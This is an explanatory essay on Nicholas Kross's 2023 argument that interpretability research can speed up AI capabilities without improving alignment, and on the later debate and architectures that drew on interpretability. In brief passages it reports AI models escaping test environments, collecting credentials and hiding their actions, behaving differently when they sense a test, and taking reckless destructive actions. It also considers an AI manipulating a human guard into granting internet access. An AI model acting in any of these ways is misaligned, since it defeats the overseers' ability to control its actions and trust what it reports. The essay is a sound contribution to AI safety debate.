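# Nicholas Kross's 2023 argument that some interpretability research is dangerous

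## Kross's definition of dangerous interpretability work and his four rules

Interpretability is research into what happens inside a neural network when it produces an output. A neural network computes with millions or billions of numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts until the outputs are good. No engineer writes the resulting program, and having all the weights does not explain why a language model picked one word over another. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has pointed out that developers can therefore find "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a model past its safeguards, only by trial and error. If they could look inside the model, they might be able to block jailbreaks systematically.

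For reasons like this, interpretability usually counts as safety research. In *Why and When Interpretability Work is Dangerous*, Nicholas Kross (2023) argued that much of it may do more harm than good, because it can make AI systems more powerful without making them safer. The essay appeared on LessWrong, an online forum that hosts much of the discussion of AI risk. Kross begins with two examples of what interpretability researchers do.

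One is OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*. A neuron is a small unit in the network whose activity varies with the text the model is reading. One neuron might respond to fractions, another to times of day. The OpenAI team had GPT-4 write a short description of what activates each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, a much smaller model, and then score the descriptions. The vast majority scored poorly, but over 1,000 neurons, roughly a third of one percent, got a description that accounted for most of their strongest activity. OpenAI conceded that even a high-scoring description only gives a correlation, without explaining the mechanism behind it.

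The other example is a more detailed study of a much smaller network. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a network to add two whole numbers modulo 113, which means adding them and keeping the remainder after division by 113, as a clock does with 12. They then worked out from the weights how it did so. The network places each number on a circle. For inputs *a* and *b*, it computes the sines and cosines of *wa* and *wb*, where *w* is 2π*k*/113 for some whole number *k*. Standard trigonometric identities turn these into the sine and cosine of *w*(*a* + *b*), which is equivalent to rotating by one angle and then by the other. For every candidate answer *c*, the network computes cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which peaks when *c* is the right answer. It does this for five values of *k* and adds the results, so the waves reinforce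 one another at the right answer and interfere destructively elsewhere. To check this explanation, the team deleted those five frequencies, and performance fell to chance, whereas deleting the other 95% of frequencies improved it slightly. Researchers call this kind of reverse engineering mechanistic interpretability.

### The worry, and the occasion for the post

People in AI safety often sort research by its effect on capabilities and alignment. Capabilities are what an AI system can do, and capabilities research makes systems more powerful or cheaper to train. Alignment means making a system pursue the goals people intend. Those who expect very powerful AI to be dangerous by default want alignment to be solved before such AI is built. On this view, a safety project may leave everyone worse off if it also speeds up capabilities, a side effect called a "capabilities externality".

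In 2023 this worried newcomers. Many of the jobs were at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which build the most powerful models, and some newcomers had heard people describe mechanistic interpretability as capabilities research outright. In April of that year, Hobbhahn and Chan (2023) noted in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* that several people had already raised the concern. Kross had a personal stake in it, as a programmer with a computer science degree who hoped to move into alignment full time. In *Why I'm not yet a full-time technical alignment researcher*, which he posted a few days before the interpretability essay, he wrote that funders want public evidence of talent, but publishing a good alignment idea might speed up capabilities.

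Kross posted the essay on 28 May 2023 as an entry for the AI Worldviews Contest, which the grantmaker Open Philanthropy had launched that March with $225,000 in prizes. Schukraft and Favaloro (2023) had invited essays on either of two questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they defined, roughly, as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. Kross chose the question that asked how likely it is that, if AGI arrives by 2070, humanity loses control of it and suffers an existential catastrophe. He concludes that the probability of ruin will tend to rise if safety-minded researchers keep going into interpretability, but he doesn't estimate that probability. The contest drew 135 submissions, and Kross's was not among the six winners Schukraft listed in *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews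 Contest*.

At least six weeks earlier, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on alignment, had made a related claim in *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous* (2023). Soares supports interpretability research and ranks it among the best work that large numbers of people can do step by step. He guessed that the field was not yet close to insights that would significantly improve capabilities, and that it needed to grow, which secrecy would hinder. But he expected that a field successful enough to matter would stumble on serious capability improvements before it saved anyone, and would have to stop sharing its work openly before then. He considered it much more urgent to keep direct capabilities research private.

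Soares thinks the danger grows as the field succeeds and lies mostly in the future. Kross focuses on the kind of project, and his test applies to a researcher choosing what to work on now. Soares also wanted more people to work on interpretability, whereas Kross thought an influx would probably make things worse.

### The definition and the rules

Kross defines interpretability work as dangerous when it makes an AI system more capable overall but leaves it no better aligned with what humans want. What decides the matter, he adds, is whether the work gives humans more control over the system. From this he draws four rules of thumb that researchers can apply to their own projects:

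1. A project is dangerous if it gives a sharper picture of an AI's thought patterns but no reliable way to change them.
2. A project is less dangerous if people use it to make an AI system they rely on safer at the price of making it weaker or less general.
3. A project is dangerous if it makes powerful models easier or cheaper to train. Kross likens this to making every graphics chip on Earth ten times as fast.
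4. A project is less dangerous if it works as a steering mechanism for an AI's behaviour, or together with one.

Two of the four rules concern steering, which is one half of the alignment problem as Kross divides it. Steering cognition is about whether people can control the thoughts and behaviour of a powerful mind at all. The other half, choosing values, is about what they should point it at if they can. In *My AI alignment research agenda and threat model right now*, a companion post from the same month, Kross borrows an analogy with a rocket to the moon. Steering corresponds to the basic physics, without which no rocket goes where anyone wants, and values correspond to the flight plan. He hopes for a reliable theory of human values whose details an AI could fill in by observation, since he does not expect a person to write out the complete list by hand.

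Kross calls interpretability essential to the steering half, because a crew that cannot tell where its boat is will struggle to get better at steering it. But knowing the boat's position is not enough to steer it. Kross also gives the example of a self-driving car about to hit a wall, where predicting the angle of impact more accurately does not help the people inside.

Kross takes his idea of how interpretability could become steering from John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher whose mentoring programme Kross was about to join. *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (Wentworth, 2022) proposes to "just retarget the search", a plan that needs two assumptions. First, the AI must develop an internal concept that matches something people would want it to aim for, such as human values or the user's intentions. (Wentworth bases this on the "natural abstraction hypothesis",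 roughly the idea that different minds tend to arrive at the same concepts.) Second, the AI must contain a general-purpose search process, which takes in a goal and looks for ways to reach it. Given both, researchers with good enough tools would locate the concept and the search process, then rewire the search to aim at the concept.

If this worked, it would remove the danger that training leaves an AI with a goal nobody chose. People would still have to decide which target to choose, and Wentworth says he would not trust the method with a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong target could be fatal. Kross also concludes from the plan that somebody needs a theory good enough to confirm that the rewiring constrains all of the AI's thinking, not just part of it.

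The assumption about search drew the most doubt. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, argued with Wentworth about it in a thread that LessWrong later reprinted as *Highlights: Wentworth, Shah, and Murphy on "Retargeting the Search"*. Shah argued that a model limited to 10^15 operations cannot compare 10^100 plans, so most of its intelligence must come from the shortcuts that determine which plans it considers, and changing the goal would leave those shortcuts as they were. Wentworth answered that many shortcuts depend on the surroundings and carry over from goal to goal. In a maze, for example, straight-line distance is a useful guide to any exit. He added that only the outermost search needs a new target, since it can still call smaller searches for its subproblems. Shah granted that a trained system could have this structure but still expected real ones to be more specialised.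 Another commenter under Wentworth's post offered the chess program Stockfish as a counterexample, since its specialised knowledge of won positions would be nearly useless if the goal were to hold as many pawns as possible instead of winning.

Commenters on Kross's post discussed a cruder kind of steering, which is to find the neurons behind a bad behaviour and delete them. The commenter who raised it warned that the network may behave unpredictably without retraining, that retraining may bring the bad neurons back, and that repeated deletion favours bad neurons that escape detection. A second commenter expected steeply diminishing returns, using the example of a model that has learned chess from human games. Deleting the right neurons might raise its play to around the 90th percentile of those games, but almost no such deletion would make it play like Stockfish. The commenter expected the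 same limit to apply to the moral quality of an AI's decisions.

### Where the definition and the rules disagree

Suppose an interpretability team discovers something about how language models store facts that cuts the cost of training by 10% and also makes the resulting models easier to steer. A laboratory with a fixed budget can now buy about 11% more training. The work is not dangerous by Kross's definition, because the gain in capabilities comes with a gain in alignment. It is dangerous by his rule on cheaper training but less dangerous by his rule on steering, and Kross gives no order of priority among the rules.

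Read literally, Kross's definition doesn't count a project as dangerous if it improves alignment at all, however much it also boosts capabilities. Kross seems to want something closer to a comparison, since he says the definition fits the popular idea of weighing how much a project speeds up alignment against how much it speeds up capabilities. On that reading, the invented discovery could be dangerous or not, depending on how much easier the steering became.

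The rule on observation conflicts with the definition in another way. Nanda and colleagues gave an extremely sharp picture of how one network computes. They could break its ability to add but offered no way to redirect its computation, so their project counts as dangerous under the rule. It is harmless under the definition, because the network does sums that a pocket calculator can do and understanding it made no AI system noticeably more capable.

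Kross could answer that this kind of knowledge leads to capabilities later. Perhaps it does, but that is hard to predict. According to *Deconfusing "Capabilities vs. Alignment"*, another LessWrong post, even people deep in the field have little more than better-than-random intuitions about whether a given technique will open up a new way of building AI. This difficulty is also the best defence of having rules, because researchers can check whether their project includes a means of steering, but they usually cannot predict what strangers will do with the results in three years. The drawback is that the rule on observation will flag a lot of harmless work.

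The rule will also flag some useful work. Shah made a point in the exchange with Wentworth that counts against it, though he was not writing about Kross. In a safety method called debate, two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Even weak tools, which can show only that certain neurons are active, would let one system point out that its opponent is thinking about making pathogens. Nobody has steered either system at that point, but the judge knows more and can act on it. Similarly, a company might look inside a new model, dislike what it finds and decide not to release it. In Kross's analogy, people are in a car already speeding towards a wall, whereas this company is checking the steering before anyone gets in. Such a check is very useful, and by Kross's own standard of human control it should count in a project's favour.

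One commenter on LessWrong wrote that Kross's definition describes a trade-off between alignment and capabilities, whereas his rules look more like principles that forbid certain work regardless of its benefits. Kross called this a good point and replied that both senses of "dangerous" fit, because his basic idea was that most interpretability work makes it more efficient to train or use increasingly powerful models. On this account, the rules depend on a factual claim about most of the field. If the claim is true, they are a reasonable shortcut for applying the definition. If most interpretability work turns out to have little effect on capabilities, the rule on observation loses its support. Kross's reply also doesn't settle how to treat a finding that improves both capabilities and steering.

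Two other readers named dangers that the definition leaves out. The first asked who would do the steering, since better control over a language model could help somebody mass-produce fake news with a consistent ideological line, or make the model leave out neutral points of view. Kross largely agreed. At the time, he thought the most likely path to disaster was that people who control an AI would use it to prop up their own power, and the world would then get worse until some AI escaped control altogether. He treated a lasting dictatorship, with a surveillance state running on fairly weak AI, as a separate danger that also matters. The concession is awkward because his rules call steering work less dangerous. He briefly makes the same admission in the companion post, where he writes that solving steering while neglecting values would limit the risk of extinction but make way for what he calls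 S-risks, meaning risks of suffering on an enormous scale.

The second reader worried that interpretability tools could make a dangerous AI more credible. If such an AI has no internet access and asks a human guard for it, the guard can dismiss whatever it says as a probable lie. If interpretability tools verify its statements, the guard may start to believe it, which makes the AI far more persuasive. The reader was unsure that such tools would ever work on highly capable systems. But many people support interpretability because they hope to catch advanced AIs lying, and a tool that can detect a lie can also confirm a true statement that an AI makes for its own ends. Kross did not reply to this comment.

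## The sealed laboratory and the check against the real world

Kross uses a thought experiment, which grew out of a question someone asked him on Discord, to support his claim that most interpretability work helps capabilities. In it, a laboratory does only interpretability research. Its researchers can read anything published outside, but none of their own results leave the building. The question is whether a person who takes a job there speeds up capabilities research.

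The answer depends partly on which models the laboratory studies. If it can only study existing models, such as ChatGPT, it needs less computing power and cannot advance capabilities by training a bigger model. Kross still considers this case harmful, because the knowledge it produces would speed up development, either internally or when the laboratory shares it with trusted partners. If the laboratory trains its own models, especially ones that rival the best language models, he thinks it is likely to advance capabilities. It could study toy models instead, but Kross suspects that these are so easy to interpret that studying them may be useless.

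Kross then considers how widely the laboratory shares its results. If it shares them with nobody, no other developer can use them to make AI safer. If it shares them with a few trusted, leading companies, he expects those companies, even if they mean well, to get more out of their models without making them easier to steer. If it publishes everything, the same thing can happen everywhere else. Kross calls this a "damned if you do, damned if you don't" decision tree, in which every branch either speeds up capabilities (through sharing or through building models) or wastes alignment donors' money.

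Kross's charge of acceleration doesn't fit the branch in which the laboratory uses existing models and shares nothing. The laboratory has no models of its own to improve, and it would no longer be sealed if it shared its work with trusted partners. Its staff may waste their time, but nobody's AI gets better, so the answer to Kross's question is no. He can condemn every branch only by counting two different harms. Acceleration makes the world more dangerous than if the laboratory had never existed, while wasted work adds no danger but uses people and money that could have done some good elsewhere.

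The case against training models in secret is also weaker than it looks. A laboratory that privately matches the best existing model has not advanced the state of the art. To do that, it would have to build a better model than anyone else's, and the danger would then come from having built it, whether or not anyone there studied its internals. Toy models are not always easy to interpret, either. Nanda and colleagues needed careful reverse engineering to explain the tiny network they studied.

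The remaining branches, where results get out, depend on a prediction about how companies will behave. Kross also leaves out the option of sharing the laboratory's verdicts but not its methods. The laboratory could, for instance, tell a company that a new model seems to be hiding something. The company could then delay the release, and it would learn little about how to build a stronger model. Kross grants that an organisation could plausibly avoid all the failures he describes, since much depends on the details, but he complains that he saw little evidence of the leading companies trying to.

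### Three signs that interpretability is safe

Kross then turns to the real world. He asks what people would see if interpretability were speeding up alignment more than capabilities, or speeding up neither, and names three signs:

- Several schools of thought would compete to explain how neural networks think, and researchers would treat new results from top laboratories as evidence for or against them.
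- Developers would quickly adopt interpretability techniques in their most important models to make them safer, even at some cost in capability.
- Interpretability would slow down advances in capabilities or have no effect on their speed.

In May 2023 Kross found little of this. Rival research agendas existed, but new interpretability results hardly seemed to affect them. Developers used some of the techniques in training, but he knew of no case where a finding from an interpretability tool had changed the direction of a mainstream model's development. Capabilities were advancing quickly, which he took mostly as a sign that interpretability made little difference either way. He concluded that the work was "often ignored or not-very-useful in practice", and far from fully dangerous, at least for now.

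These signs are a poor way to tell dangerous research from useless research. If developers ignore interpretability research, it will fail the adoption test, but it will also do very little to speed up AI. The sign about schools of thought has almost no bearing on danger. Physicists in the 1930s had lively disputes about the atomic nucleus, which experiments helped to settle, and their field still led to the atomic bomb.

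### From "not very useful" to a higher risk of catastrophe

Kross nevertheless closes by claiming that an influx of safety-minded researchers will tend to raise the probability of ruin, which alignment researchers call P(doom). He says interpretability research could increase P(doom) if it isn't closely tied to research on steering, if the results go to the public or to the leading AI companies, or if it draws money and people away from more direct alignment research. If the work is too low-level to help anyone steer, or too superficial to detect deeper misalignment, he writes that it "wouldn't decrease" P(doom).

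Kross's evidence does not support most of this. The conditions about steering and release matter only if interpretability findings help people build or use more powerful AI, and he had just found that the work often went unused. If he replied that it will become useful later, as Soares expected, his check on the world of 2023 would not be evidence for the claim. Only the concern about competition for money and people is consistent with a field that mostly achieves little, and Kross doesn't show that the newcomers would otherwise have done something better.

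Kross's thought experiment contains a stronger argument, that interpretability might reveal only a model's surface problems. Its developers would fix those and trust the model more, while its deeper faults remained. Superficial work could then increase P(doom), which is worse than failing to reduce it. Three years later, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), described false confidence as perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability. In its hypothetical example, a team examines 30% of a model's computations and reports that it found no mechanism for deception, when the mechanism may be in the other 70%. This harm doesn't require a gain in capabilities, so Kross's definition of dangerous work doesn't cover it. He also gives no case in which interpretability misled a developer in this way.

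### Segerie's critique and Ngo's reply

Later in 2023 Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, who went on to co-found the French Center for AI Safety, argued in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that interpretability was taking up too much talent. He quoted Kross's closing sentence among his reasons for thinking that the field might be harmful overall. His main objection was that people can probably achieve almost any goal of interpretability more easily without it. If DeepMind announced that it had caught a language model deceiving people, Segerie would expect ordinary prompting to have contributed more than interpretability. He also expected the first human-level systems to write out their plans in English, where people could read them.

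Segerie cited figures suggesting that many newcomers to AI safety were choosing interpretability. At ARENA, an AI safety training programme, 14 of the 16 final projects in June 2023 were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other technical hackathons. He wanted more people to work on technical questions in AI governance, tests for dangerous capabilities, and adversarial training (training a model on inputs designed to make it fail).

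A person who had run ARENA objected that the final projects were meant to teach engineering and group work, and that many participants chose interpretability because they had spent a lot of time around people who did it. So the ARENA figure is weak evidence about participants' later careers. It also doesn't show how many of them would have worked on alignment otherwise. Segerie himself called interpretability a very engaging introduction to AI research, and someone it attracts from outside the field isn't leaving another alignment project.

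Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, agreed that junior researchers were probably overweighting interpretability but strongly disagreed with the rest of Segerie's argument, which he thought used the wrong kind of reasoning for new science. Before anyone understood electricity, nobody could have listed its uses, and Galileo would have struggled to justify astronomy on practical grounds. Ngo considered interpretability the best bet for a principled understanding of deep learning, and thought this was enough to recommend it. He thought alignment researchers spend too much effort reasoning backwards from the outcome they want, and should also follow lines of research that give useful feedback now.

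Segerie objected that one could defend any research direction this way, and that somebody still has to weigh the good against the bad. Ngo replied that Segerie had listed alternatives without really arguing that they were valuable. Segerie conceded this about governance and coordination work and said he hoped to make the case in another post.

Ngo is right that the benefits of basic research are hard to foresee, but so are its harms, and Kross could use the example of electricity just as well. A funder can't decide from either point whether the next ten researchers should go into interpretability. That depends on what they would achieve elsewhere, which neither side had estimated. Barez and colleagues still list opportunity cost among the field's risks, and they advise investors to compare the likely gain in safety with other uses of the money before making large investments in mechanistic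 interpretability.

In a later review of his own post, Segerie said some of its claims were now incorrect. He had become more optimistic about interpretability, mainly because of sparse autoencoders, a method that finds combinations of neurons corresponding to recognisable concepts. But he could not name a mechanistic technique that beat more classical methods at a practical goal on a realistic task. He was glad that ARENA and other programmes had since broadened their teaching, which should ease the crowding he had complained about.

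### Do rival schools of thought now exist?

Some parts of Kross's complaint about schools of thought have held up better than others. By 2025 interpretability researchers were openly divided between a pragmatic and an ambitious approach. Pragmatic researchers choose tasks they can test on today's models as stand-ins for problems with future ones, such as finding a model's hidden goal. They will use any method that works, including methods that don't examine the model's internals. Ambitious researchers want to reverse-engineer the whole model because they believe partial understanding cannot rule out a hidden failure or deception. They admit that current tools fall far short of this, and propose starting with loose measures of success and tightening them as the tools improve.

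Kross's rules would favour the pragmatic camp, since much of its work involves steering. Ambitious research aims to understand a network as precisely as possible and may go years without offering a way to change it. Its supporters can reply that if a model can hide its faults from partial inspection, people who steer it without fully understanding it may not know whether they succeeded. Kross's rule on observation does not address this argument.

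Barez and colleagues count six research orientations. Besides these two, some researchers describe how abilities form during training, some try to predict and prevent bad behaviour before training ends, some train models to explain themselves, and some automate the analysis. These groups disagree mostly about how to study networks and for what purpose, whereas Kross asked for competing answers to how networks think. Barez and colleagues also note that the orientations can be combined, and they don't choose a best one.

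Research on small networks matches his sign better. Modular addition is an example of a group, which in mathematics is a set of things with a rule for combining any two of them. The shuffles of a deck of cards form another group, since one shuffle followed by another is also a shuffle. In 2023 a team led by Bilal Chughtai proposed an explanation of how networks learn to combine the elements of a group. It used representation theory, which describes groups with matrices. In 2024 another team argued that this explanation was incomplete and proposed one based on cosets, the equal-sized blocks into which a smaller group divides a larger one. In 2025 a third team showed that both explanations were incomplete and gave a broader one that covered them.

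Kross was looking for this kind of progress, in which new results overturn or absorb older explanations. But the networks perform a narrow mathematical task, and Barez and colleagues take them as a warning that several explanations may fit everything researchers have observed, even after careful experiments.

By the time Segerie wrote, interpretability results had begun to provide evidence for and against general theories of neural networks, though they had not decided between them. Researchers trained a network only on sequences of moves in the game Othello, and it developed an internal model of the board. A commenter on Segerie's post argued that most current theories of deep learning would not have predicted this, and that a good theory should explain it.

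### Interpretability in released models

What developers do with interpretability has changed more clearly. Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the field was in an awkward position in 2025, because success stories were multiplying but its researchers still met with scepticism or dismissal. One success was an auditing exercise at Anthropic, which Amodei describes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A "red team" deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and several "blue teams" tried to find out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some used interpretability tools productively.

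The exercise showed that the tools could help investigate an artificial flaw that the organisers already knew about. It did not show that the tools were necessary. Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would probably find a wide range of problems in a leading model, including tendencies to deceive or seek power. Anthropic's goal is for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

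The company has since used interpretability on models it meant to release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved differently when it picked up signs that it was being tested, so good behaviour in a safety test might not carry over to ordinary use. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers found a way to suppress this awareness by adding a pattern, called a steering vector, to the model's internal activity. They could then test how the model behaved without that awareness. Interpretability served here as a steering mechanism in Kross's sense, but it steered the model during an evaluation rather than permanently repairing it.

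Developers publish the results of such tests in system cards, documents that describe a model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, included a wide-ranging alignment assessment. According to *Section 4a*, part of an online summary of the card, interpretability techniques regularly revealed internal representations of rule violation and concealment while the model was doing something it shouldn't, even when its written reasoning showed no sign of this. Anthropic also held the model back for a new 24-hour period of alignment testing before staff could use it in agentic tools, where it acts on its own over many steps.

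This is evidence against Segerie's hope that people could rely on reading a model's plans in English. It also has a weakness he had identified. If part of a network responds to guns, the network may be dangerous or may only be good at recognising guns. A representation of concealment is similarly ambiguous, though it is more worrying when active during a forbidden action than when the model is summarising a spy novel.

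Showing that interpretability made a released model safer is harder. Early versions of Mythos Preview escaped from their restricted test environments, collected login credentials and covered up what they had done. *Overview*, another page of the same summary, reports that the final version did such things far less. It also describes an analysis of the model's internals, which found that representations of positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act more impulsively. But this doesn't show that the analysis caused the improvement, since developers can also train a model to behave better by observing only its behavior.

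When Anthropic released the next generation, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, it rated the level of misaligned behaviour as low. In the June 2026 system card, however, it reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to serve a user's goals. Interpretability analyses indicated that the model was aware that these actions were transgressive while it was taking them. As in Kross's example of the self-driving car, seeing the problem more clearly did not remove it, though Anthropic could still have chosen not to release the model.

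Kross's finding that developers ignore interpretability is therefore out of date, at least for Anthropic. The rest of his sign, that developers would accept a less capable model for the sake of safety, has much less support. A day's delay before internal use is a small sacrifice, and none of these cases shows Anthropic giving up a capability because of what it saw inside a model. Simpler methods also remain competitive. Barez and colleagues note that prompting often controls a model's behaviour better than intervening on its internals. They also cite a 2026 study of AI agents that investigate other models, in which tools for reading a model's internal activity gave the agents no clear advantage.

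## How interpretability findings could make AI more capable

Kross's argument depends on interpretability findings helping people build stronger AI systems. Hobbhahn and Chan described three ways this could happen. A finding might improve a model directly or give somebody the idea for a new design. Interpretability tools might also speed up developers' trial and error, for example by showing early on whether a model has learned a certain concept. In April 2023 they knew of no attempt to make a network more interpretable that had also made it more capable, but they did know of two capabilities papers that cited an interpretability finding as a core motivation.

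### Attention sinks

The clearest direct improvement since then concerns attention, the central component of the transformer, the standard design for language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, an attention head compares that token with all the earlier ones, gives each a weight, and collects information from them in proportion to those weights. The weights must add up to one, even when no earlier token is relevant.

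Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that many heads deal with this by putting most of their weight on the first few tokens, whatever those tokens happen to be. They called these tokens attention sinks. The finding explained a practical failure. To save memory in long conversations, developers had tried to keep only the most recent tokens, and the model's output fell apart as soon as the first ones were gone. Keeping the first four tokens along with the recent ones fixed the problem, and models then ran stably over 4 million tokens. (They still could not recall anything from the discarded text.)

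Potts uses attention sinks as an example of interpretability proving useful in practice. OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, give each attention head a learned extra term in the calculation of its weights, which lets the head attend to nothing. OpenAI compared this to attention sinks. Researchers had found something odd inside a model, and a leading company later built a remedy into a product. The gain was modest, though, and the researchers had set out to make long conversations cheaper to run. This is more an example of capabilities researchers using interpretability than of safety research spreading to capabilities work.

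### From induction heads to H3

The case that worried people in 2023 began with safety-minded research. In 2022 a team at Anthropic led by Catherine Olsson described "induction heads", attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text. If a story has mentioned "Ms Okafor" and the model has just read "Ms" again, an induction head finds the token that followed the earlier "Ms" and makes "Okafor" a more likely next word. To make this possible, a head in an earlier layer first marks each token with the one before it. The induction head then searches for a token whose mark matches the current token. Olsson's team argued that such heads account for most of a transformer's ability to learn from examples in its prompt.

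That December, Fu, Dao and colleagues (2022), in *Hungry Hungry Hippos*, used the idea to improve a rival to attention called a state space model. Attention goes back over all the earlier tokens every time, whereas a state space model carries forward a summary of fixed size, the state. When it reads input *u*ᵢ, it updates the state and produces an output:

*x*ᵢ = **A***x*ᵢ₋₁ + **B***u*ᵢ  and  *y*ᵢ = **C***x*ᵢ + **D***u*ᵢ

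Training sets the four matrices, and **A** determines how much of the old state survives. These models needed little compute for long texts but were poor at language. To find out why, the team gave small versions two artificial tasks. In the induction task, a special token appears twice, and the model must repeat whatever followed it the first time. In associative recall, the model reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and then "a", and must answer "2". Attention solved both tasks, but the existing state space models did not. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models lacked the ability to remember what came after a particular token and to compare tokens in different places.

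They designed a layer, H3, to supply both. Like attention, it computes three signals from the input, called **Q**, **K** and **V**, and combines them as follows, where ⊙ means multiplying number by number:

output = **Q** ⊙ SSM_diag( SSM_shift(**K**) ⊙ **V** )

The "shift" model holds the last few tokens and moves each down one place when a new one arrives. When the layer reads the "2" in the example, the shift model still holds the "a" before it, so the first multiplication passes the "2" on. The "diagonal" model can then store the "2" for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the multiplication by **Q** outputs the stored "2".

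The table gives Fu and colleagues' main results. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. A perplexity of 20 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. The task scores come from two-layer models, and the perplexities come from models with about 125 million parameters (weights).

| Design | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text | Perplexity with two attention layers added |
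|---|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | not reported |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | not applicable |

H3 closed most of the gap with transformers, and *Advancing Intelligent Sequence Modeling* (2025), a survey of these designs, credits it as the first to do so. The results in the last column make the interpretability insight look less important. Gated State Spaces had failed the induction task almost completely, but with two attention layers it also beat the transformer and came within 0.2 points of H3. A little real attention seems to supply most of what H3 was designed to imitate. This matters because nearly all the successful models of 2025 and 2026 keep some attention layers.

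The approach is appealing because it needs less computation. Attention compares every pair of tokens, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length *N*, while H3's grows roughly with *N* log *N*. If a text grows from 1,024 tokens to 65,536, which is 64 times as long, the pairwise comparisons increase 4,096-fold and *N* log *N* only about 102-fold. But state space models in general had this advantage before anyone described an induction head. H3 also ran fast because the team wrote better software for graphics chips, work that did not draw on interpretability. The research on induction heads helped explain why these more efficient designs were bad at language, though Fu and colleagues also drew on a 2016 paper about an older kind of network, from which they took associative recall.

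### Hyena and Mamba

A few months later, many of the same people produced a successor, described in *Hyena Hierarchy* (Poli, Massaroli and colleagues, 2023). They replaced the state space models with long filters generated by a small network, and alternated these with multiplications like H3's. They chose among designs using an extended set of artificial tasks, which they said were grounded in mechanistic interpretability. In a blog post announcing the work, also titled *Hyena Hierarchy* (Hazy Research, 2023), the Stanford group wrote that Hyena would not have been possible without several earlier advances, including "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". They cited, among other papers, Nanda and colleagues' study of modular addition. Nanda had said that he would be pretty surprised if that study proved directly useful for capabilities. Hyena doesn't show that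 he was wrong, since its design relies on recall and induction and not on trigonometry, but the citation does show that capabilities researchers drew inspiration from interpretability work on a quite different subject.

Hyena nearly matched a transformer of 355 million parameters, with a perplexity of 9.2 against 9.1, and used about 18% less computation, which the paper rounds to 20%. At the smaller size the paper tested, the reduction was under 1%. Hyena was 100 times as fast as a highly optimised version of attention on texts of 64,000 tokens, but slower on texts shorter than about 4,000 tokens.

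Poli and colleagues also found that designs ranked in the same order on the artificial tasks as on real text, a result that may matter more for Kross's argument. A developer can therefore reject a bad design after training a two-layer toy model instead of a full language model. This speeds up trial and error, and it required a good idea of what attention is for but no sophisticated tool.

Tri Dao, who had worked on both H3 and Hyena, then developed a more successful design with Albert Gu. An H3 layer treats every token by the same fixed rules. In *Mamba* (2023), Gu and Dao let the current token change the rules, so that the model can store an important word and ignore filler words. They say they built on intuition from two artificial tasks, one of them induction heads, and they based the architecture partly on H3. Their 3-billion-parameter model matched transformers twice its size.

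### What became of the line

The LessWrong user who publicised H3 as a case study in 2023 thought that H3 and Hyena would probably not shorten the time to advanced AI by much, and that this type of architecture was unlikely to become the state of the art. The forecast was right about H3 and Hyena but looks less accurate for related architectures. According to *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026), the largest version of Nvidia's Nemotron-H has 54 layers of Mamba-2, an updated version of Mamba, and only 10 of attention. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 has one layer of full attention after every three layers of Gated DeltaNet, which adds to Mamba-2 a rule for overwriting an old memory when a new value arrives for the same key.

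*Beyond Standard LLMs*, by the machine learning writer Sebastian Raschka, describes a team that went back from such layers to regular attention because the layers did badly at reasoning and at conversations with several turns. Soon afterwards, Zhang and colleagues' *Kimi Linear* (October 2025) presented a refinement of Gated DeltaNet called Kimi Delta Attention. It now makes up 69 of the 93 layers of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026. Raschka's *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes* reports that the November update, K3.1 Pro, kept all 69.

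According to the company, K3 trailed only the best closed models at its release. Kimi (2026) reports that K3 is about 2.5 times as efficient as the previous model, but that figure also reflects other changes to the architecture and better training methods and data, so nobody outside the company can say how much the new attention contributed. Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* argues more broadly that hybrids beat pure transformers in theory and in practice and learn more from each token of training text.

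A line of research that drew on the discovery of induction heads has reached models near the frontier, but it's much harder to show that it wouldn't have done so without that discovery. Approximations of attention that need less compute date from at least 2020, before Olsson's team published, and every developer who wanted to offer long contexts had a strong financial reason to pursue them. Kimi Delta Attention also descends from those approximations at least as directly as from H3. Interpretability probably brought such models forward a little, perhaps by months, by helping designers see which weakness to fix. Even a speedup that small is a capabilities externality of the kind Kross feared. His third sign is that interpretability has no effect on the speed of capabilities progress, and this speedup is a reason not to treat that sign as satisfied.

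### How often interpretability influences other research

H3 is one case, chosen because it was alarming. In *From Insights to Actions* (2024), Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues tried to measure the influence of interpretability across language technology research. They built a citation graph of more than 185,000 papers, consisting of everything published at two leading conferences between 2018 and 2023, plus the papers that cited that work or were cited by it. They also surveyed 138 people in the field and annotated 556 papers by hand.

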